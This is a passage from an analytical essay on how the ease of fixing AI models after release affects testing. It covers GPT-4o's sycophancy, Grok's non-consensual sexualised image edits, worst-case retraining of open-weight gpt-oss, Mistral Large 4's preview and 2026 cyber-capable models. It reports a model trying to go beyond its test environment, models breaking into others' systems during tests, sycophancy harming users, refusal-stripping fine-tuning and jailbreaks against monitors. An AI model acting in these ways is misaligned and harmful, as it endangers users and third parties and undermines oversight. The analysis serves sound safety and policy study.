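Sycophancy probably makes this drawback worse, because users may be especially sorry to lose a model that always takes their side. They would then be opposing the fix because of the fault itself, and those who object most strongly may include some of the people the fault is harming. Protests are therefore a poor guide to whether a withdrawal is right.

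Keeping a model available longer to satisfy its admirers also prolongs the time in which it can harm other people. Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from medication in January and February 2026, during the extra six months. If OpenAI had kept to its decision in August, she would have been using a different model. Nobody knows how that model would have responded, and the allegations may not hold up in court.

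### From six months to a few days

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor, safer and better aligned before releasing it publicly. It added that later systems might sometimes need longer, and asked for regulation so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

Testing periods seem to have become shorter instead. Several of the suits allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to about a week in May 2024 to launch ahead of Google. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers now sometimes had only days to assess new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance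 between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's reply could be correct. In the basic model, automation shortened the optimal testing period and still left fewer faults at release. An AI model that closely resembles its predecessor may also need less testing, as Firefox's smaller releases did. The six months for GPT-4 included work to improve the model, so comparing them directly with the days outside testers had to look for dangers is misleading.

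Automation helps most with faults that someone has already thought of. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and testers working by hand find about a tenth of the remaining ones each week. After 26 weeks, 7 are left. Now suppose automated tests can find 80 of the faults fifty times as fast, while the other 20 still need people to explore the model. After one week, the automated tests have found practically all of the 80, but 18 of the other 20 remain. If the company releases the model then, it has run far more tests than in the 26 weeks of manual testing but ships more than twice as many faults, nearly all of a kind that the automated tests don't cover.

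| | 26 weeks by hand | One week, mostly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Faults left that automated tests can find | 6 | fewer than 1 |
| Faults left that need people to explore the model | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | about 19 |

The sycophantic update did well on the automated evaluations, and only the people who talked to it sensed a problem. So whether a shorter schedule cuts testing depends on how much time it leaves for work that OpenAI has not automated, rather than on the number of tests OpenAI runs.

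Competition is at least as plausible a reason for the shorter schedules as easy fixes. The allegation about GPT-4o's launch is explicitly about beating Google, and OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was about efficiency. Neither mentions the ease of fixing a model after release.

### Cheap patches and accumulated debt

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents an economic model of this pattern of releases. In the model, an AI company alternates between quiet periods, small patches and rarer "pivots", such as a switch to a new base model. The company privately tracks the state of its technology and reputation, and releases a patch when this state reaches one threshold and pivots when it reaches another. It patches often because patches cost less than pivots and are easy to reverse.

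In the model, "reversible" means reversible for the firm, measured by what changing course would cost whoever took over the company if it could not pay its debts. A user's lost job or lost health counts only if it affects the company's reputation or income. By this measure the April update was an easily reversed patch, but it still reached most of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

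Buhai's model also predicts that companies will publish less about performance and safety just before a major release. If so, buyers get the least new information when they most need it. The prediction still needs testing against companies' actual disclosures.

The 2026 paper *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* questions whether fixes will stay cheap. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that will mean more work later. The paper defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between an AI system's safety approach and the one it needs. It argues that this debt is harder to manage than technical debt because AI systems' abilities and uses change unpredictably, and closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. Most of the harm also falls on third parties, and attackers or the AI systems themselves may exploit a gap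 while it is open.

A few unsolved problems can raise the average cost of a leftover fault enough to justify more testing than before, just as the fix that failed one time in ten did in the basic model. A developer that estimates its fix cost from the patches it has made so far could easily miss this, because that estimate leaves out the problems it could not patch.

The GPT-4o case partly supports this view. OpenAI could remove the April update in a day but did not permanently replace the underlying model until February 2026, and the families allege in their suits that people were being harmed throughout. But OpenAI says its newer models handle such conversations better, which would mean the gap was closing without a scientific breakthrough. Independent tests of old and new models on long, distressed conversations would be better evidence than the company's assurance or the number of lawsuits.

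## Grok's image editing, 2025–26: harm to people who were not users

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mainly harmed people who had not asked it for anything, whereas most of the lawsuits over GPT-4o concern people who had used it. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, had Grok turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, which then appeared in public. xAI could change the feature within days, but this did not remove the pictures already online.

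### From launch to the January restrictions

A user could ask Grok's public account on X to alter someone's photo, and the result would appear there for anyone to see. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, which draws on a report by the news agency AFP, says that an edit button arrived just before Christmas 2025 and that complaints followed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, dates the launch to 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

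Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Journalists who asked about the problem at first got only the reply "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). X's safety team gave its first official response on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of public complaints. It said that X removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it. The response included no change to Grok, as *X blames users for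 Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* pointed out. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this rule covered all users everywhere, but that a second rule, against generating new images of real people in such clothing, applied only where the images were illegal. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

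The new rules only partly worked. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports on 15 January that the editing block was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Reuters found in tests that Grok would sexualise pictures even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

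### How many images there were

CCDH's figure is the best estimate of the total because it comes from a random sample of everything Grok posted. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts behind that estimate. The New York Times made a more conservative estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the first days.

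| Study | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

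CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error on the share of sexualised images is about 0.7 percentage points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate of about 23,000 images appearing to show children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images.

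These margins cover only sampling error, and the choice of what to count matters more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and used AI to help sort the images. It also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million pictures may therefore show people who had agreed to them, or people who do not exist.

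A smaller study suggests that the people pictured usually had not consented. The Guardian reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin had collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters of them asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, also found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to PoliticsHome.

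### Why the people in the pictures had no protection

The people in the other cases all had some choice. CrowdStrike's customers had signed a contract, cancer patients had agreed to take a drug, and ChatGPT's users could stop using it. Women whose photos other people gave to Grok had no such choice. Some had X accounts, but closing them would not have stopped anyone from uploading a picture found elsewhere.

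The case is a very clear example of harm to third parties. Even if xAI had published all its test results before launch, the people in the photos could not have withheld payment in response, because they were not buying anything.

Changing the product protected people whose photos nobody had yet altered, and would have protected more if it had come sooner. CCDH's estimate averages about 273,000 sexualised images a day. If X had imposed its first restriction on 3 January, when it issued the statement blaming users, there might have been well over a million fewer. This figure is rough because the number of images varied from day to day and the restriction did not stop all of them.

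The change did nothing for people already depicted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood. If the sample is representative, about 6,700 such images were still up a day after X announced its block. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that images stayed reachable at their own web addresses after X removed the posts. X could have fixed both problems with more effort, but it had no way to delete copies that people had saved or sent to others.

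Search results can still link a person's name to sexual material after the material is deleted. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 37 members, it found search results linking the name to sexual material that might have been deleted or might never have existed. A colleague or employer who sees such a result is unlikely to investigate whether the material ever existed.

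In the basic model, a developer can justify almost no cut in testing when the harm continues after the fix, so xAI's ability to change Grok overnight was a poor reason to test image editing less.

### Too little testing, or a decision to allow it?

The public evidence about xAI's testing before the launch is mostly indirect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents. X has also published three annual reports on the risks of its services, as EU law requires, and none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". This evidence doesn't show which tests xAI ran on image editing, but it doesn't suggest a thorough search for ways to misuse the feature.

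The fault would also have been very easy to find. A tester only had to upload a photo of a woman and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. The images of children were rarer, about one in 200 in CCDH's sample, but if the first users had behaved like the later ones, a trial that produced 1,000 images would have included about five of them, with less than a 1% chance of including none. CrowdStrike's missing twenty-first value was much harder to find, since months of ordinary use had not revealed it.

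So xAI probably skipped the tests because it was willing to allow the pictures, at least those of adults, rather than to save money. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value", and points to the launch of a "spicy" mode for Grok's image generator. Musk's own bikini post and X's first restriction, which left the feature available to anyone who paid, also support this explanation.

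The company may even have gained from the pictures. X's head of product said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors suspect, but have not proven, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. If a fault brings in more business than it costs, w in the basic model is negative, and the developer has no selfish reason to look for the fault before release or to fix it afterwards, whatever the fix would cost.

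Sexualised pictures of children are harder to explain this way. X said it had zero tolerance for them, and it had little obvious to gain from allowing them. Perhaps xAI decided to allow sexualised images of adults and relied on a filter to recognise children, without checking how often the filter failed. That would be a lapse in testing. xAI might have expected to correct such failures later, but it has not said so publicly, and when the failures became public it first responded by threatening the users.

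### Investigations without a verdict

Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its block two days later, Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

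Under British law, Ofcom could investigate the spread of illegal images on X, but not their creation by Grok as a standalone service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. The offence of creating such images was also not yet in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

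Ofcom's investigation of X was still open after nine months, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026, last updated 14 October). Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it immediately. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had made no findings on those duties and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

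The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. It has not reached a decision. In January it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Vergnolle argues that X was legally required to include Grok in its risk reports, and that failing to enforce the law here would be a bad sign for less clear-cut cases.

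Some governments moved faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok on 10 and 11 January, before X announced its wider restriction. California opened an investigation on 14 January, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Blocking a service is much quicker than proving that it broke the law, but it also cuts off people who were using it harmlessly.

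### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

European lawmakers were already revising the EU's AI Act when the scandal broke, and they added a ban on nudification apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026) dates the agreement between Parliament and Council to 7 May and the final adoption to 29 June. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

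Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the two parts of the EU ban. The first covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, against producing this content.

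This puts the duty before release, where it belongs when a later fix can't help the victim. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, made the same argument when the ban took effect, saying that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

However, the ban's wording may not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show her intimate parts or sexual activity, and CCDH counted such pictures among its three million. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which may clarify its scope, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

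Unlike a drug company, a developer also doesn't need a regulator's approval before launch, so the ban's effect on testing depends on whether developers expect to be punished. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €500 million earns €5 million from a banned feature and sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine of €35 million. The expected fine is €3.5 million, less than the feature earns, so a company that cared only about money would take the risk. The fines also don't compensate the people depicted, who would have to rely on liability law.

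NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day or two after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but Shultz and colleagues had already warned that most of this harm comes from small sites, often based abroad. They want the EU's rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

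## Open-weight models: release without recall

xAI could change Grok for everyone at once because it ran Grok on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power when it publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, known together as gpt-oss, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

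### What a developer can still fix

A developer can publish a better version of an open-weight model and stop offering the old one. But it can't withdraw the copies people already have, add safeguards to them, or see how people use them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals or to cause harm, and OpenAI couldn't add protections or cut off access.

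A new version of an open-weight model helps only if people install it. A company that uses the model to answer customers' questions will probably want the corrected version, but someone who uses it to write malware will keep the old one. So a new version can correct honest mistakes reasonably well, but it does very little to prevent misuse.

The fix cost is in effect infinite for a copy that nobody updates. The harm is still finite because people eventually stop using old models, but that can take a long time. Suppose a fault does 5 of harm a week. If the developer of a hosted model fixes it after one week at a cost of 5, the total loss is 10, and the best testing period in the basic model is 16.1 weeks. If the same fault stays in an open-weight model that people use for 100 weeks, it does 500 of harm, and the best testing period is 55.2 weeks. Even if users replace half the copies with a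 repaired version after the first week, the best period is still about 49 weeks.

A faster way to update hosted models would lower only the first of these figures, so it gives a developer no reason to test an open-weight model less.

### Repairs by users and outside researchers

Users of an open model don't always have to wait for the developer to fix it, because anyone with the weights can train a copy further. OpenAI pointed out that companies could do this to make gpt-oss more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Companies had some reason to do so. In a test where users tried to make the model disobey the instructions of the company running it, the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini.

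Researchers can also study an open model more closely than a hosted one. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, partly so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour and researchers could learn how well such monitoring works.

If someone finds a fault in an open-weight model and publishes a repaired copy, everyone can use it. Otherwise, companies may waste money by each repairing the same fault. If 1,000 companies each spent $5,000, they would spend $5 million on a repair the developer might have made once for far less.

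The developer of an open model also can't take it away from users who want to keep it. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested its withdrawal could have kept using it, but so could anyone it was harming.

These arguments for open release are good when a fault mainly hurts the person running the model, who has the means and a reason to fix it, but much weaker when it hurts someone else. For example, the women whose photos Grok altered could not have fixed a copy of the model on a stranger's computer.

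### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2. The company first planned to release the new one in early summer 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reported that Altman postponed the June launch because of an unexpected research result, so the first delay was not for safety reasons.

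OpenAI announced the second delay in July, a week before the new launch date. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a senior researcher at OpenAI, also wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

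The company announced that it was testing for longer because it would not be able to undo the release. This is unusually direct evidence that the ease of a fix affects how much a developer tests. In most of the earlier cases, one can only guess whether it had any effect.

### Testing what an attacker could make of it

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that this misses the main danger, because an attacker can change the model after downloading it. They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

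OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and made versions that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then compared these with o3, one of its best hosted models, and with open models from other companies. It did not release the altered versions.

Before the retraining, the released model gave safe answers at least 96% of the time in every category of OpenAI's standard tests. Afterward, it refused almost no unsafe requests and largely kept its general abilities. An open model's refusal rate at release is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get from it.

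The results on dangerous abilities were more reassuring. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests. The altered model also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

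Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get further. I would add that attacks get easier over time, because the weights stay the same while retraining methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The results of testing an open model therefore have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, not just until the developer's next review, as with a hosted model.

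### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities of AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers the model could not have seen.

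METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six urgent ones. The sixth was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. So although METR could examine how OpenAI ran the tests, it could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

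The review had other limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its account because of a nondisclosure agreement. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

Even so, the review let governments and other critics see more of the care OpenAI had taken. These groups can pressure a developer even when the people most at risk are not its customers.

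### How the hosted releases differed

OpenAI released two hosted products around the same time. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, came out on 17 July, and GPT-5 followed gpt-oss in August. OpenAI treated both as having High capability in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that either had reached that level.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with safeguards that it could keep changing. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes monitors that the company could "rapidly update" when it learned of new attacks. OpenAI also turned off the agent's memory at launch and limited its network access, and said it might revisit both decisions. VentureBeat reported that the company had a protocol for patching vulnerabilities within hours of finding them.

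The hosted models did not get less testing. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that over 400 outside testers worked a total of more than 5,000 hours. From May until the August release, the UK's AI Security Institute repeatedly looked for ways around the biological safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them in response.

| | gpt-oss | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological capability | Below High, even after hostile retraining | Treated as High |
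| Main question for testers | What can an attacker do without the safeguards? | Can an attacker get past the safeguards? |
| OpenAI's control after release | It can publish a new version | It can change safeguards or restrict access for everyone |

OpenAI was willing to offer GPT-5, which it treated as High, as long as it kept control of the model, but it justified publishing gpt-oss by arguing that even an altered version stayed below High. This is broadly how a developer should respond when it can't recall a model after release. GPT-5 may well have received more hours of testing than gpt-oss, so comparing hours alone would wrongly suggest that OpenAI set a stricter standard for the hosted model.

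Other factors may explain some of the difference. OpenAI had not published a language model's weights for years, and Altman also said that this was "new for us", so inexperience may explain part of the delay. A dangerous open model would have badly embarrassed the company. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its most capable models to itself, whatever their risks. GPT-5 needed more testing than gpt-oss because it was more capable. But none of this explains why OpenAI tested gpt-oss against hostile retraining. The natural explanation is that it could not step in after release.

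### Comparing a release with what is already available

The harm an open release adds depends on what people could do without it. If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, one more makes little difference. Wallace and colleagues relied on this comparison more than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" found that on most biological tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A retrained version of gpt-oss did somewhat better overall than other open models, but the researchers had not retrained those models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

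OpenAI added two strong Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to its comparison when they came out partway through the testing. A delay can therefore make a release look less risky without making the model any safer.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another problem with the argument, which is that small increases in danger add up. Suppose serious danger begins at a score of 100, the best open model scores 80, and each new release scores 4 points more than the last. The fifth release reaches 100, yet each developer can truthfully say that its model scored only 4 points higher than the best one already available. A developer therefore has to consider the total danger as well as the amount its model adds.

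Other open models are a better benchmark for an open release than hosted models, because nobody can recall them either. If the only model with comparable capabilities is hosted, its developer can still restrict access to them, and an open release would remove that possibility.

### How far open models trail

Open models usually trail the best hosted ones, so their developers can learn from other companies' experience. The size of the gap depends on the test. On a difficult set of health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 30.0%, close to the 31.6% scored by o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But GPT-5, released the same month as gpt-oss, scored 46.2%.

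The gap was still visible in October 2026, when the French company Mistral presented Large 4, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Gerke's *Large 4* reported that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of it in software development. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that Mistral ranked the model first among Western open models on a general index, but behind open models from China.

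A gap of several months is useful if people use it to study the misuse of hosted models of similar ability. This gives the developer of an open model some of the information that makes waiting worthwhile, before it makes an irreversible release. But the gap only delays the danger. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level if progress continues, and that developers will then need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful retraining.

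### Mistral Large 4's hosted preview

Mistral offered a hosted preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. According to news.at, the weights came out on 29 October.

This is a sensible kind of staged release. During the 23-day preview, Mistral could still change the model for everyone or cancel the release of the weights. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Mistral also said that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the weights came out. Such a version is closer than the ordinary preview to what an attacker would have.

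Mistral may have learned something from these tests. When it published the weights, it acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards accordingly, though it did not clearly attribute the adjustment to the preview. By Mistral's own figures, the model refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate measured for an open model. At the preview, Mistral had advertised that Large 4 refused security tasks much less often than the leading closed models. Both claims can be true if the model distinguishes well between attackers and defenders, but confirming that would require independent tests.

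Even the 96.6% would offer limited protection once people have the weights. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one answer. A hosting company could notice the repeated requests and close the account, but nobody monitors a private copy. A skilled attacker could also try to remove the refusals altogether, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

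The preview also raised a problem that is easier to manage on a developer's own servers. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its test environment. He said this was expected and the company had prevented it. After the release, everyone who runs a copy is responsible for preventing it. The model's size somewhat limits how many people can run it, since Mistral's examples all use eight graphics processors, but many companies and criminal groups could afford to rent those.

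The preview's value as a safety measure depends on whether a bad result could have stopped the release. Before the preview had produced any evidence, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing. A developer could make this kind of staged release more credible by announcing in advance which results would cancel the release of the weights, and by setting the date only after testing is complete.

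## The cyber-capable models of 2026: restricted access, withdrawal and harm before release

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the strongest models of 2026, which outperformed Mistral's Large 4, on their own servers. Some could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. A developer can cut off a hosted model as soon as it notices misuse, but doing so can't make data already stolen from a bank's customers private again. Both companies restricted or delayed some of their riskiest releases that year, but their models also broke into other people's systems during the companies' own tests.

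### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay. In April the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but did not release it to the public. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at finding software flaws.

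*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes what early testers of the model found. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6.

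Anthropic chose to start this release with organisations as unlike the likely attackers as possible, and gave them time to repair their software. An ordinary staged release starts with a group that resembles later users. Anthropic's approach reduces the harm a later release can do, but the developer learns rather little about how criminals would use the model.

### How a head start helps defenders

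Landolt and colleagues model this choice as a game in weekly rounds. The developer commits to a window of W weeks. Defenders get the new model immediately, and attackers get it W weeks later, when it becomes public. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also keep the model from everyone, which leaves both sides with the previous one.

The two sides then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch gradually, and it takes about nine weeks to reach all of them, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw. An attack does one unit of damage a week at first, and less as more users install the patch.

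Each step has a fixed chance κ of succeeding in any week, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Each side's average total time is the sum of the times for its steps. The table applies the paper's estimates of κ to a single flaw when both sides have the same model. It leaves out attacks that start from the patch.

| Model both sides use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | All users have the patch |
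|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 19 weeks |

With GPT-4o, the attacker is ready about four weeks before all users have the patch. With Mythos Preview, that lead grows to 12 weeks. A better model helps the defender write patches faster, but it doesn't make users install them sooner. The attacker has no such fixed delay, so it gains more from the same improvement.

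In the full game with two flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week. The defenders' total loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, presumably because patches also arrive sooner. Equal access therefore helps defenders little across this series of models, and a single release can leave them worse off if it mostly improves performance on the attackers' tasks.

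If only defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers stay with Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5. The developer weighs this gain against the cost of delay:

U(W) = u(W) − c·W

Here u(W) is the defenders' welfare, which is the negative of their loss, and c is the developer's loss from each week of delay. When c is 0.05, the best window is 24 weeks, which reduces the defenders' loss by about 3.5 and adds 1.2 to the developer's. Keeping attackers one model behind for all 48 weeks of the game would reduce the defenders' loss by only about 3.7, so a longer window would add to the developer's loss and give the defenders very little extra protection.

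### How much rests on estimated abilities

The weekly chances of success are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, simulate five security experts, who based their estimates on benchmark results and developers' own reports. The simulated panel gave Opus 4.6 a 14% chance per week of turning a known flaw into an exploit, and Mythos Preview a 26% chance.

The researchers tested how much these guesses mattered by varying them within the range of the panel's disagreement, 150 times for each of four successive releases. A head start for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials. But all five experts were the same language model, so an error they shared would not show up as disagreement, and the trials might not have accounted for it.

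The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. In the model, a head start gives defenders a better tool and attackers nothing, so it is almost certain to help defenders. Whether it helps enough to justify the delay depends on the estimates and on c, for which there are no public data. For example, with one flaw instead of two, the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12.

The model also assumes that the developer counts the defenders' entire loss as its own. A developer that counted only a tenth of it would value the 24-week head start at about 0.35, well below its cost of 1.2, and would choose a shorter window or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's choice can fall short of what is best for society, and they leave out competition between developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model during the window, the defenders' advantage ends early.

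### Fable 5 and the government's order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model: Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards and went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US and UK government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

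Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually jailbreak the model. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it planned to watch for successful attacks and block them as they appeared, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to do this. As a safety margin, it also set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, so strictly that they refused many harmless requests. Anthropic therefore planned to fix individual jailbreaks after release, but it did a great deal before release to make a serious one difficult.

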